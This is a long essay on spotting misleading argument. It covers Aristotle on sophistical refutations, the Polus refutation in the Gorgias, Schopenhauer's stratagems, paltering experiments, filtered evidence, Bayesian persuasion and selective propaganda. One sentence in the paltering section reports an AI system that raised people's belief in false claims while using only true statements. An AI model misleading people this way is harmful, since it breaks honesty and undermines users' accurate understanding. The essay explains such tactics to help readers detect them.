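He also has a test for whether someone has found the real fault. The diagnosis should apply to every argument of the same kind, and should hold even if the answerer has granted all the premises. Proving the conclusion false is not enough. Someone who walks across the room has given a good reason to reject Zeno's conclusion but has not shown where the argument goes wrong.

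In Plato's *Euthydemus*, for example, Dionysodorus tells Ctesippus, one of the listeners, that he can soon make him admit that his father is a dog. Ctesippus says that he has a dog and that it is the father of some puppies. Dionysodorus asks whether the dog is his, and Ctesippus says it is. Dionysodorus then argues that since the dog is a father and is Ctesippus's, it is Ctesippus's father, and the puppies are his brothers.

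Ctesippus claims that the dog did not beget him. If the conclusion means that the dog did beget him, it contradicts his claim but does not follow from the premises, which are only that the dog begot some puppies and belongs to Ctesippus. If "your father" means "a father that you own", the conclusion follows, but Ctesippus can accept it without giving up his claim. Both premises are true, so he would gain nothing by disputing them.

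Aristotle classes this argument as a fallacy of accident. The dog happens to be both a father and yours, but this doesn't make it your father. He rejects the view that the trick lies in an ambiguity, because he thinks nobody literally calls a slave child its master's "child". Many modern readers will disagree with him, because "your" can express both ownership and kinship, just as "my portrait" can mean one I own or one of me. But the reply is the same either way, and Aristotle himself says that people put the same argument under different headings. It also helps to ask the question the questioner left out. If Dionysodorus had asked "Did this dog beget you?", Ctesippus would have said no.

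### Did Socrates refute Polus?

The procedure should also apply to Socrates, and his argument that doing injustice is worse than suffering it is a harder test. Polus thinks that suffering it is worse but that doing it is more shameful. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, sets out the argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. One thing is more shameful than another if and only if it is more painful or worse.
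2. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing injustice is more painful or worse than suffering it.
4. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing injustice is worse than suffering it.

Polus grants the first, second and fourth steps. The conclusion seems to follow and to contradict his claim, but the words may change meaning between steps.

Gregory Vlastos raised this objection in a 1967 article, "Was Polus Refuted?", and Pakaluk (2005) explains it in *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?*. The word "painful" is incomplete until we specify who feels the pain. Socrates won Polus' agreement to the first step with examples of fine things that are pleasant to see, hear or think about. By the same reasoning, a shameful thing should be painful to those who see, hear or think about it. But in the fourth step Socrates asks whether wrongdoers feel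 more pain than their victims, which of course they don't. To match the first step, he should have asked whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful to contemplate.

Vlastos thought the answer to that question was unclear at best. Polus could have said that "resentment is more easily aroused than pity", so most people find it more painful to think of a villain prospering than of an innocent person suffering. If so, doing injustice could be more shameful than suffering it because it is more painful to contemplate, and that would not show whether it is worse.

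Pakaluk defends Socrates in *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005). He argues that we judge an act shameful for some reason, and that this reason cannot be the pain we feel when we make the judgement, because the judgement causes that pain. The pain in the first step must therefore be pain in the act itself, as it is in the fourth step. On this reading the argument is valid, and Pakaluk holds that it makes no difference if Polus accepted the first step for bad reasons.

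Pakaluk is right that this doesn't affect the argument's validity. But it does affect whether Socrates refuted Polus, because a refutation must use its premises in the sense in which the answerer granted them. Socrates' examples supported a principle about what observers feel. On Pakaluk's reading, he needed a different principle, and he gave Polus no examples to support it.

The question "to whom?" also applies to "worse". When Polus says that suffering injustice is worse, he means worse for the person who suffers it, which is why he says nobody would choose it. But an act can be shameful because of the harm it does to other people. If that harm is what makes doing injustice "worse", Socrates' conclusion and Polus' claim may both be true. To contradict Polus, Socrates has to show that injustice harms the person who does it, which is not among his premises.

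Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2016), in *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited*, calls the argument incomplete rather than fallacious. On this view, one of its main premises needs a justification, which Socrates gives later in his conversation with Callicles and in the myth that ends the dialogue. This is a reasonable way to read the *Gorgias* as a whole, but it does not help Polus, who had to answer before hearing that justification.

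Callicles objects to a different ambiguity, in the word "shameful". As Roberts reconstructs the objection, Polus was speaking of what is shameful by convention, but the first step holds only for what is shameful by nature, so the third step does not follow. Callicles adds that Socrates plays this trick on purpose. Aristotle later cited Callicles' speech and described the switch between nature and convention as the richest source of paradoxes for a contentious questioner. But Roberts finds little evidence that Polus had this distinction in mind, and agrees with the scholar James Doyle that Callicles "overinterprets" him.

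Doyle makes the best case that the argument is valuable even if it is invalid. In a comment on Pakaluk's defence, he argues that Polus cannot claim both that everyone would like to be a tyrant and that injustice is shameful. If calling something "shameful" gives nobody a reason to avoid it, people say the word only to be polite. This is a good challenge, and Socrates could have put it to Polus directly. Polus could still have answered that the word marks what other people will punish.

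### Does Socrates cheat?

In *Cross-Examining Socrates*, Beversluis (2000) defends the people Socrates questions in nine dialogues, including the *Laches*, the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*. He argues that Socrates often beats them with faulty arguments and unfair tactics, even though their views were more defensible than commentators have allowed. McPherran, in a review of the book, says that Beversluis had long suppressed his doubts about a "standard picture" that takes Socrates' description of himself at face value.

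Socrates argues badly at times, as he does with Cleinias about luck and with Protagoras about wisdom and temperance, but he is cheating only if he knows the arguments are bad. Vlastos thought Plato himself had misjudged the argument against Polus, in which case neither Plato nor his Socrates was cheating. McNeill, in *An Image of the Soul in Speech*, holds that Socrates knowingly draws fallacious conclusions but does not seriously mean to argue for them. Klosko, in *Toward a Consistent Interpretation of the Protagoras*, warns against settling the matter by saying that Plato would never show Socrates stooping to verbal tricks.

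Klosko's warning applies equally to those who assume that Socrates was being dishonest. The four steps can show that an argument fails, and in the case of Polus they show that Socrates claimed too much when he said he had spoken the truth, but they can't show whether he noticed. The person being questioned often only needs to know that the argument fails, because the right reply is the same whether the questioner is dishonest or mistaken.

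### What the questioner and answerer owe each other

Aristotle wrote *On Sophistical Refutations* as an appendix to his *Topics*, a handbook for debates in which one person defends a claim and another questions him. He says the *Topics* aims to find a method for reasoning about any problem from generally accepted opinions, and for defending a claim without contradicting oneself.

The eighth book of Aristotle's *Topics* sets out duties for both questioner and answerer. The questioner should ask yes-or-no questions and try to bring out the most implausible consequences of the answerer's claim. The answerer should defend the claim well enough that any absurdity is the fault of the claim and not of his defence. He should generally refuse premises that are less credible than the conclusion they are meant to support. If he does not understand a question, he may say so, and if it has two senses,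 he should separate them. If he grants several similar cases but refuses the generalisation, he must give a counterexample. Aristotle regards the discussion as a shared task and calls anyone who obstructs it a bad partner.

A questioner can break the spirit of these duties without committing any of the thirteen fallacies. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle describes people who draw out the argument until the answerer loses track of it, or rush him so that he cannot look ahead. They make him angry, hide which answer they want, or put their proposal next to an extreme alternative, as in "Should a man obey his parents in everything, or disobey them in everything?" After he has agreed to several examples, they use the general rule as if he had granted it too. Aristotle considers their most unfair trick to be announcing the conclusion as if the argument had proved it.

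Socrates had a good reason to demand that people say only what they think, but Aristotle also notes that a questioner can exploit this demand, because people's private wishes often conflict with the opinions they profess. He lists "Is it preferable to suffer injustice or to do an injury?" among the questions to which either answer sounds paradoxical. Polus was therefore in a difficult position before Socrates drew any inferences.

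The answerer's most useful reply to an ambiguous question is "in one sense yes, in another no". Aristotle says that people hesitate to give it because they don't want to seem obstructive, and then end up committed to a paradox. An answerer who notices the ambiguity only at the end can still correct his answer. When a question seems unrelated to the original subject, he can ask what the connection is.

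Some of Aristotle's other advice helps answerers to win rather than to find the truth. Where opinion on a subject is divided, he tells them to change their terminology, because nobody will suspect a trick and their position will become irrefutable. This also breaks the first step of the procedure, but here the answerer changes the claim after the questioner has begun to test it.

In chapter 11, Aristotle compares unfair argument to a foul in a race and classifies the people who use it by their motive. Those who merely want to win are contentious, or eristic, and those who want a reputation that will bring them money are sophists. Both use the same arguments, so a reader cannot tell them apart by checking the reasoning. Their behaviour may still differ, since someone seeking a reputation needs an audience and someone who only wants to win can do so in private.

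### Schopenhauer's stratagems

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer wrote a longer catalogue in 1831, with 38 stratagems for winning an argument. Aristotle had already described several, including making the opponent angry and offering him an extreme alternative. *Art Of Controversy* calls the first stratagem "extension": you stretch your opponent's proposition beyond its natural limits while keeping your own as narrow as you can. Writing out the claim is enough to expose this trick. But other stratagems are not among Aristotle's thirteen fallacies, and some involve no refutation.

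A debater who sees that his opponent's argument will defeat him may interrupt it by breaking off the discussion or changing the subject. No fallacy appears because the argument is never finished. The opponent should say what he was about to conclude and ask to return to it.

Another trick is to persuade the audience instead of the opponent, with an objection that only an expert can see is invalid. Schopenhauer's example is a geologist who says that rocks once crystallised from a hot fluid beneath the sea. His opponent replies that the sea would have boiled away, and the listeners laugh. To answer, the geologist has to explain how pressure raises the boiling point of water, and few audiences will sit through that. The objection breaks Aristotle's rules because its conclusion doesn't follow, but someone who doesn't know the physics can't discover this by checking the logic.

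A speaker can also put the opponent's claim in a hated category. Saying "that is idealism" or "that is atheism" suggests that the claim belongs to a familiar school and that everybody knows the school is wrong. Both suggestions need an argument, and the speaker has given none. A related trick is to appeal to the opponent's interests. A clergyman who is shown that his philosophical view conflicts with a doctrine of his church will probably drop it, but the fact that holding a view could harm his interests is no evidence that it is false.

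The last of the five is to refute a bad proof of a true claim and then announce that the claim is false. Every step of the refutation may be correct. Suppose someone says that a bridge is unsafe because it is old, and an engineer shows that many old bridges are safe. This refutes the reason given, but the bridge may still be unsafe for another reason, such as rusted cables. A reader can catch this trick with the second step of the procedure, because "age does not make a bridge unsafe" and "this bridge is unsafe" can both be true.

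Schopenhauer thought ordinary people behave like this, not just scoundrels. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) quotes his view that people in a dispute look for the mistake in the other person's thinking before their own, and defend what they said even after they come to doubt it. The paper also cites a study of about two hundred American students by Hample and colleagues, which concluded that arguing is fundamentally an attempt to defeat someone. A sample of students from one country is weak evidence for a claim about human nature, but the finding fits Schopenhauer's description.

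He also defended holding one's ground. He said that we attack a counter-argument even when it looks true and forceful, because we believe that "another argument will occur to us" that overturns it or confirms our original claim. Someone defending a true claim can lose an argument because they have not yet found the right reply. *Dialectic And Eristic* gives the example of criminal cases that courts reopened because some people kept defending a convicted person against strong evidence and eventually found new evidence that they thought decisive.

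Aristotle says that people under questioning often miss a fault they would see at leisure, which is a good reason not to give up a belief the moment one runs out of answers. Someone who cannot find the mistake in Zeno's argument against motion, for example, should still believe that things move, because he is far surer of that than of Zeno's premises. Laches might have kept his definition of courage if he had thought longer about his beliefs on foolish endurance.

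But this defence doesn't justify all of Schopenhauer's stratagems. It justifies keeping a claim under consideration, and perhaps continuing to argue for it, but not interrupting the other person or misstating what he said. His claim may also be true even if he has no good reply yet, and those tricks make it harder for either side to find one. The defence could also excuse holding on to any claim indefinitely, because anyone can hope that a better argument will turn up later. A defender who cannot answer an objection should say so, lower his confidence as much as the objection warrants, and name the premise he suspects. He can then ask for more time. Aristotle recognised that some arguments take longer to solve than a debate allows.

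## How true statements and valid reasoning can mislead

Aristotle's conditions apply only to what an arguer says, so he can meet them and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an estate agent tells a buyer that a house has a new roof and new gutters, but doesn't mention that the cellar floods every winter. Both statements are true, and both are reasons to expect a dry house. A buyer who wrote out the argument and checked each line would find nothing wrong.

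No further fact can make the conclusion of a sound argument false. But most arguments about the world only make their conclusions probable, and one more fact, such as the state of the cellar, can make a probable conclusion improbable.

### Paltering

Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and from keeping quiet. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its manager expects them to be flat next year. If a buyer asks about next year, the manager can lie and say that sales will grow. If the buyer already assumes they will, the manager can keep quiet and not correct him. Or he can palter by answering that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years.

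Past growth does not guarantee future growth, so the manager's reasoning would be invalid if he had argued that sales would grow. But he never said they would. The buyer draws that conclusion himself, because people normally assume that an answer is relevant to the question.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to be common. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered and 21% said they lied outright. About a third thought their palters were honest. Other researchers have challenged data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of Rogers's four co-authors, and Gino's collaborators have since recorded where the data in their joint papers came from. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of Gino's four co-authors on this paper say that Gino helped collect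 data for the executives' survey but for none of the other studies, and the fourth does not know. This is no evidence against the survey, but it makes the experiments safer to rely on.

In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Some participants could tell the truth or lie by saying it had never had problems. The others could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. A sale earned a $1 bonus, and the experimenters set the chance of a sale at 30% for the truth, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie. Although the lie was more likely to earn the bonus than the palter, only 55% of those who could lie did so, while 71% of those who could palter did.

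In the central experiment, eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who, unknown to them, worked for the experimenters. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer always planned commercial development, and the experimenters prompted the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied that they would build housing, and the rest paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards each seller wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and then learned the buyer's real plan.

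| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price accepted | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. The differences between the two were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than thirty sellers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Before they learned the truth, the sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

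These sellers had asked the right question about the future, but most did not notice that the buyer had replied about the past instead of answering it. If a seller had asked "Is that a no?", the buyer would have had to admit the plan, refuse to answer or lie outright. It is often worth asking again, because people are more reluctant to lie than to mislead with true statements.

Paltering can also prevent a deal. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over the land by online chat. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more than buyers told to answer honestly. But 15% of the paltering group failed to reach a deal, against 2% of the honest group, and across all pairs the two groups' profits were about the same. The buyers who paltered rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they learned of the paltering, rated it at 2.8. A fifth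 of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. Someone who palters may therefore sincerely deny having misled anyone. An AI system told to use only true claims has also raised people's belief in false ones, so a rule against saying anything false is not enough to keep people from being misled.

### Five heads and five missing tails

Selected evidence can mislead even a listener who calculates correctly. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 75% of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and gets five heads and five tails, but tells a listener only about the five heads.

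A head is 1.5 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one (0.75 ÷ 0.5). A listener who treats the five heads as the whole record therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1 for the biased coin, or about 88%

A tail is only half as likely from the biased coin (0.25 ÷ 0.5), so the full record gives:

1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.24 to 1 for the biased coin, or about 19%

The five heads were real and the listener's arithmetic was right, but she now favours the coin that the full record makes less likely. She can avoid this error without seeing the tails. If she knows that the speaker made ten tosses and reported every head, she can work out that the other five were tails and also reach 19%.

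The correct answer depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If he had decided to toss the coin five times and report whatever happened, 88% would be correct. If he had kept tossing until he had five heads and then reported only those, his report would have been the same whichever coin he had, so the listener should stay at 50%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes the same point with a similar example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A speaker tosses a coin ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the right conclusion "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. The listener should consider both that the fourth toss was heads and that this speaker chose to report it.

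In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky adds that a listener can learn from when a one-sided speaker stops. Suppose the speaker reports only the heads, one at a time, and the listener knows he tossed the coin ten times. After the fifth head, she should be 61% confident that the coin is biased, because a biased coin gives at least five heads 98% of the time and a fair one 62%. If he then says he has finished, her confidence should drop to 19%.

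In ordinary arguments nobody knows how many tosses there were. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests asking how good a case the speaker could have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. The listener should become more confident in the claim if the actual case is better than that, and less confident if it is worse. Estimating this takes some knowledge of the subject, but the comparison explains why a weak argument from a skilled and well-paid advocate can count against his side.

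### Writing the conclusion first

The day before, Yudkowsky had published *The Bottom Line*, a post about how such one-sided cases come to be written. It describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes give some indication of which one. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with true signs that favour B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

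Yudkowsky argues that the clever arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, because he would have written it whatever the signs were. The inquirer's conclusion, by contrast, depended on the signs.

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing argument is some evidence even from a hired arguer. This is right about the argument as a whole, and Yudkowsky can accept it. The last line tells us nothing about the diamond, but the blue stamp above it does. How much the whole page is worth depends on how many signs the arguer had to choose from. If there were only three and he cites all three, his case is strong. If there were hundreds, he could probably have filled a page for either box.

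A different objection is that honest people also write the conclusion first. *Against the Bottom Line* describes the normal order of thought as reaching a conclusion by intuition, looking for reasons that support it, and then checking those reasons. Bias enters at the last stage, when people stop checking too early because they like the result. This seems true to life. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and nobody holds that against the proof. Starting from the conclusion is honest if the person would have dropped it had the check gone badly, which the hired arguer would not have done.

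Yudkowsky meant the post mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. His example is a driver who does not want to pay for new brakes even though the old ones squeal. The driver can find reasons why the car may not need fixing, but those reasons will not affect whether it stops.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Requiring people to disclose everything they find may not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this decision can matter, using the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to get each case right.

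Three in ten defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, so with no investigation she would acquit everyone. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always found the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. Instead, he designs one that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. He has to report every result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

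Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor's investigation flags all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. A flagged defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, and that is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because if he flagged more innocent people, most flagged defendants would be innocent and the judge would acquit everyone.

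This works because the prosecutor loses nothing by revealing that the 40 defendants without a flag are certainly innocent. The judge would have acquitted them anyway. Removing all doubt about their innocence lets the prosecutor raise the judge's estimate of guilt for the other 60 to 50%, just enough to convict. But he cannot raise the judge's average estimate. Sixty defendants at 50% and forty at 0% still average 30%, as they must when a listener reasons correctly and knows how the evidence was produced.

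Unlike the land sellers, the judge has only accurate beliefs. When she thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, half of such defendants are. But the investigation doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is still right in 70, rightly convicting 30 people and rightly acquitting 40, but she also sends 30 innocent people to prison. Evidence can therefore be honestly reported, complete and correctly understood and still serve only the person who designed the test, so a judge in this position should ask why nobody ran a more informative one.

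A real prosecutor has less control than the one in the example, since defence lawyers can order tests and witnesses can come forward on their own. But parts of the example are realistic. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, but can choose whether to ask for a DNA test. A school can also help its students find jobs by giving only coarse grades, so that employers cannot tell the good students from the very good ones. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result, but a company can still choose a trial that is unlikely to produce one.

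### A propagandist who shares only real studies

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter the growing evidence that smoking causes cancer with their own science. Their committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed research favorable to the industry and questioned the rest. Historians have documented the campaign, but it is hard to tell how much it delayed regulation, since many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies gave money to politicians. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to test whether selectively sharing real studies could by itself mislead people.

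In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, scientists who think B is better test it on patients, share the results with some colleagues, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of B, hear from some scientists and update in the same way. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those in which B happened to do badly. He does not invent or alter any results, and he does not influence the scientists.

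In many runs the scientists correctly settled on B while the policy makers became nearly certain that A was better. A calculation for one of the settings Weatherall and colleagues used shows why. Suppose B works 55% of the time and twenty scientists each test it on ten patients. About 26% of such studies will have more failures than successes, so the propagandist gets about five misleading results a round. An average study has one more success than failure, but an average misleading study has about three more failures than successes. The propagandist's five studies therefore offset about sixteen average ones, far more than a policy maker can get by hearing directly from only a few scientists.

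Larger studies are the best protection. If each study has 100 patients, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. It also helps if B is much better than A, or if the policy makers consult more scientists. If they still consult the same number, adding scientists to the field often makes things worse, because the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

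The propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the ones he likes. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. If he can afford to test 1,000 patients, a single study of them all would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. If he instead ran a thousand studies of one patient each, B would fail in about 450 of them, and he could publish those. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often more effective than this, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

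They describe the policy makers as rational, but this is true only in a limited sense. Like the listener who hears about five heads, the policy makers treat each result as if nobody had selected it. They may also count a study twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. A policy maker who knew the propagandist's rule could allow for it, as the judge does with the prosecutor's investigation. The model therefore shows that selected studies can mislead people who do not correct for selection. Most readers of the tobacco pamphlet were probably in this position, since they could not have known how many studies it left out.

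People trying to be fair can also mislead, because giving each side equal time is a way of selecting evidence, and it makes a lopsided record look even. In another version of the model, the policy makers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They still move towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reports everything, and never faster than when he picks two results at random. American broadcasters worked under an official fairness rule from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

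A company can also influence research by funding scientists who already use methods that suit it. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of a class of drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Industry-funded studies measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they worked very well. Later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry-funded studies may have been accurate about heartbeats, so someone checking them for errors could have missed the increase in deaths.

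### When selection misleads

People can leave things out and still argue honestly, because everyone who argues has to be selective. A lecturer cannot describe every study, and a review article that included everything would be useless. Socrates, too, chose which of Laches' beliefs to compare with the definition of courage, and did not look for the ones that supported it.

But selection misleads only when the arguer chooses evidence because it helps one side, the listener reasons as if the arguer had not, and the omitted evidence would change the conclusion. A doctor who cites only the three largest trials of a drug is selecting by size, and would have cited them whatever they found. A defence lawyer does choose evidence that helps one side, but the jury knows this, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to point out what was omitted. A lecturer who mentions one study out of twenty does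 not mislead if the other nineteen agree with it.

Socrates' selection of beliefs was mostly harmless for a different reason. If three of Laches' beliefs really conflict, they conflict whatever else he believes. But the selection does affect which belief he gives up. If a questioner brings up only cases that count against a definition, the definition looks like the obvious belief to drop, so the questioner should also ask what the answerer would say in its favour.

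A listener can check for misleading selection by asking how many studies the arguer looked at and why they chose these. Someone who chose studies for their size or quality can usually answer. The answer should also cover how the evidence came to exist, because the prosecutor and the makers of the heart drugs did most of their selecting before there was any evidence to report.

A listener can also ask what the arguer would have said if the evidence had pointed the other way. The curious inquirer would have written down a different number, while the clever arguer would have found other signs to support the same conclusion. If she would have heard the same conclusion either way, she should give the conclusion itself no weight and judge only the facts offered for it, allowing for how many the arguer had to choose from.

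Omissions are hard to notice, so it helps to decide, before hearing the case, what a full account would contain. Someone buying a house can list the roof, wiring, cellar and neighbours before the agent starts talking, and will then notice if nobody mentions the cellar. Someone reading about a heart drug can decide beforehand that the number of deaths matters most, and then check whether it is reported. A listener can also ask the arguer for the best evidence against his own claim. It is a good sign if he offers a serious difficulty, though a skilled advocate may offer a weak one to look honest.

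These questions are easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an unwelcome argument by calling its evidence selected. Yudkowsky warns against this. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side, so they learn nothing new when their opponent leaves those points out. If the opponent mentions a blue stamp they did not know about, it is still evidence for box B, and they should change their minds a little. Discounting evidence because it was selected is meant mainly for people who are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

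## How to tell whether an arguer is after truth or victory

Even after checking an argument's logic and asking what it leaves out, a listener may want to know what the arguer is trying to do. The answer affects how far she can rely on what he tells her next and whether it is worth pointing out his mistakes. To distinguish arguing for truth from arguing to win, philosophers have looked at the arguer's purpose, his concern for the truth, the rules of the exchange, how he treats the listener, and whether he would say something else if his claim were false.

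### Purpose

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a person's purpose, not skill, makes him a sophist. He wanted honest speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question too, so that they could see how things really stood and answer an opponent who argued unfairly. A teacher who studies Aristotle's thirteen fallacies to expose them has the same knowledge as a swindler and differs only in how he means to use it.

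But an arguer's purpose doesn't always match their conduct. Suppose a biologist wants above all to humiliate a rival, and knows that only a correct result will do it. She runs the fairest experiments she can and would drop her hypothesis if the results contradicted it. Her colleague sincerely believes that he wants the truth, yet he finds a flaw in every study that contradicts him. Judging by purpose, we would say that only he is after truth, but she is more likely to give a reliable answer.

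### Concern for the truth

In what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called sham reasoning, it is "the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Susan Haack quotes this in an imaginary conversation with Peirce in Partisan Review (1997), and develops the idea in a second Partisan Review essay (1997) that describes two kinds of pseudo-inquirer. A sham reasoner makes a case for a claim that nothing would persuade him to give up. A fake reasoner makes a case for a claim to advance himself, and doesn't care whether it is true.

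According to Haack, sham and fake reasoners both have a motive to avoid looking closely at contrary evidence, to play it down and to explain it away, and fake reasoners are especially prone to write obscurely. A genuine inquirer is ready to say where his own evidence is weakest and to admit that somebody else has found the truth he was looking for. Sham and fake reasoners can still arrive at the truth and argue well for it, because commitment and ambition make people work hard.

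She grants in the same Partisan Review essay that real people have mixed motives and deceive themselves, so few fit one type neatly. She therefore looks at the institutions they work in. If journals and universities reward work that is fashionable and impressively obscure, they will get more sham and fake reasoning. An observer can look at these rewards too, since it is easier to find out what an arguer gains by winning than how he feels about the truth.

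Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, describes someone who cares even less about the truth than a liar does. A liar has to think he knows what is true, because he designs his lie around it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits him without paying attention to whether it is true. He hides the fact that he isn't trying to get things right. Frankfurt considers this the greater threat to truth, because people who do it often may lose the habit of attending to how things are. He says that bullshit need not be false, and compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made.

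Frankfurt's description, indifference to the truth, fits a student who bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read. It is a worse fit for a careful politician who answers a question about hospital waiting lists with figures on hospital spending that his staff have checked twice. He cares a good deal whether each sentence is true, but doesn't care at all whether voters end up with a true picture. Indifference also doesn't describe the zealot, who cares intensely about the truth and is certain that he already has it. Peirce's description does cover the zealot, because no evidence could change his conclusion.

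### The rules of the exchange

Wanting to win is not always a fault. Chess players want to win, and nobody thinks worse of them. Many scholars of argument therefore judge the exchange instead of the arguer's state of mind. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six main types of dialogue in 1995, which Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, summarise by how each starts and what it is for:

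| Type of dialogue | Starts from | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | Settle the issue on the merits of each side |
| Inquiry | An open problem | Find out whether something is true |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Reach a prudent decision |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests | Make a deal |
| Information-seeking | One person knows what another wants to know | Share the knowledge |
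| Eristic | Antagonism | Settle how the two sides stand to each other |

In an eristic dialogue, each side tries to defeat the other and uses reasoning partly to intimidate. Two people may agree to this, as students do in a debating contest. But Krabbe and van Laar note that one party can also force it on someone who thinks he is having a different kind of dialogue. Cleinias expected the two brothers to teach him, and he answered as a pupil would. On this view, the brothers' offence was changing the type of dialogue without his agreement.

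Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006), in *Strategic Maneuvering*, also accept that people may want to win. They assume that arguers normally try to be both effective and reasonable, choosing the points, wording and appeals that suit them best. This "derails" when the wish to persuade leads someone to break a rule of critical discussion. For example, pointing out that an opponent said the opposite last year is fair and often powerful, but it becomes a fallacy if the speaker does it to avoid answering the present argument.

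Van Eemeren and Houtlosser admit that the boundary is not always clear. Every fallacious move has a sound counterpart that looks much like it, and few people openly abandon the rules, because they don't want to seem unreasonable, so they stretch an accepted move instead. Whether a move breaks the rules also depends on the setting. Citing a statute can properly settle a point in court, but not in a public debate about whether the statute is just.

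Judging arguers by whether they follow the rules works well for quarrels, debates and trials, where people can want to win and still behave properly. But an arguer can follow every rule and still care only about winning, like a prosecutor who reports every result of an investigation he designed to get convictions. A friend who is desperate to find out the truth may also break the rules by interrupting, losing her temper and misstating what others have said, and it would be a mistake to infer from this that she wants to win.

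### How the arguer treats the listener

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, made a related distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and are ready to give reasons for what they say if challenged. In strategic action, a person tries to get a result by influencing others. Strategic action can be open, as when a union threatens to strike, or concealed, as when someone pretends to seek an understanding and exploits the listener's trust to get his way.

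Philosophers now discuss the concealed kind mainly as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. On the most common view, a manipulator bypasses the listener's reason or interferes with it, for example by frightening her. If that were right, an arguer who gave only good reasons could not be manipulating anyone.

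*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that a manipulator can use good reasons. Gorin starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, but Gorin replies that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better.

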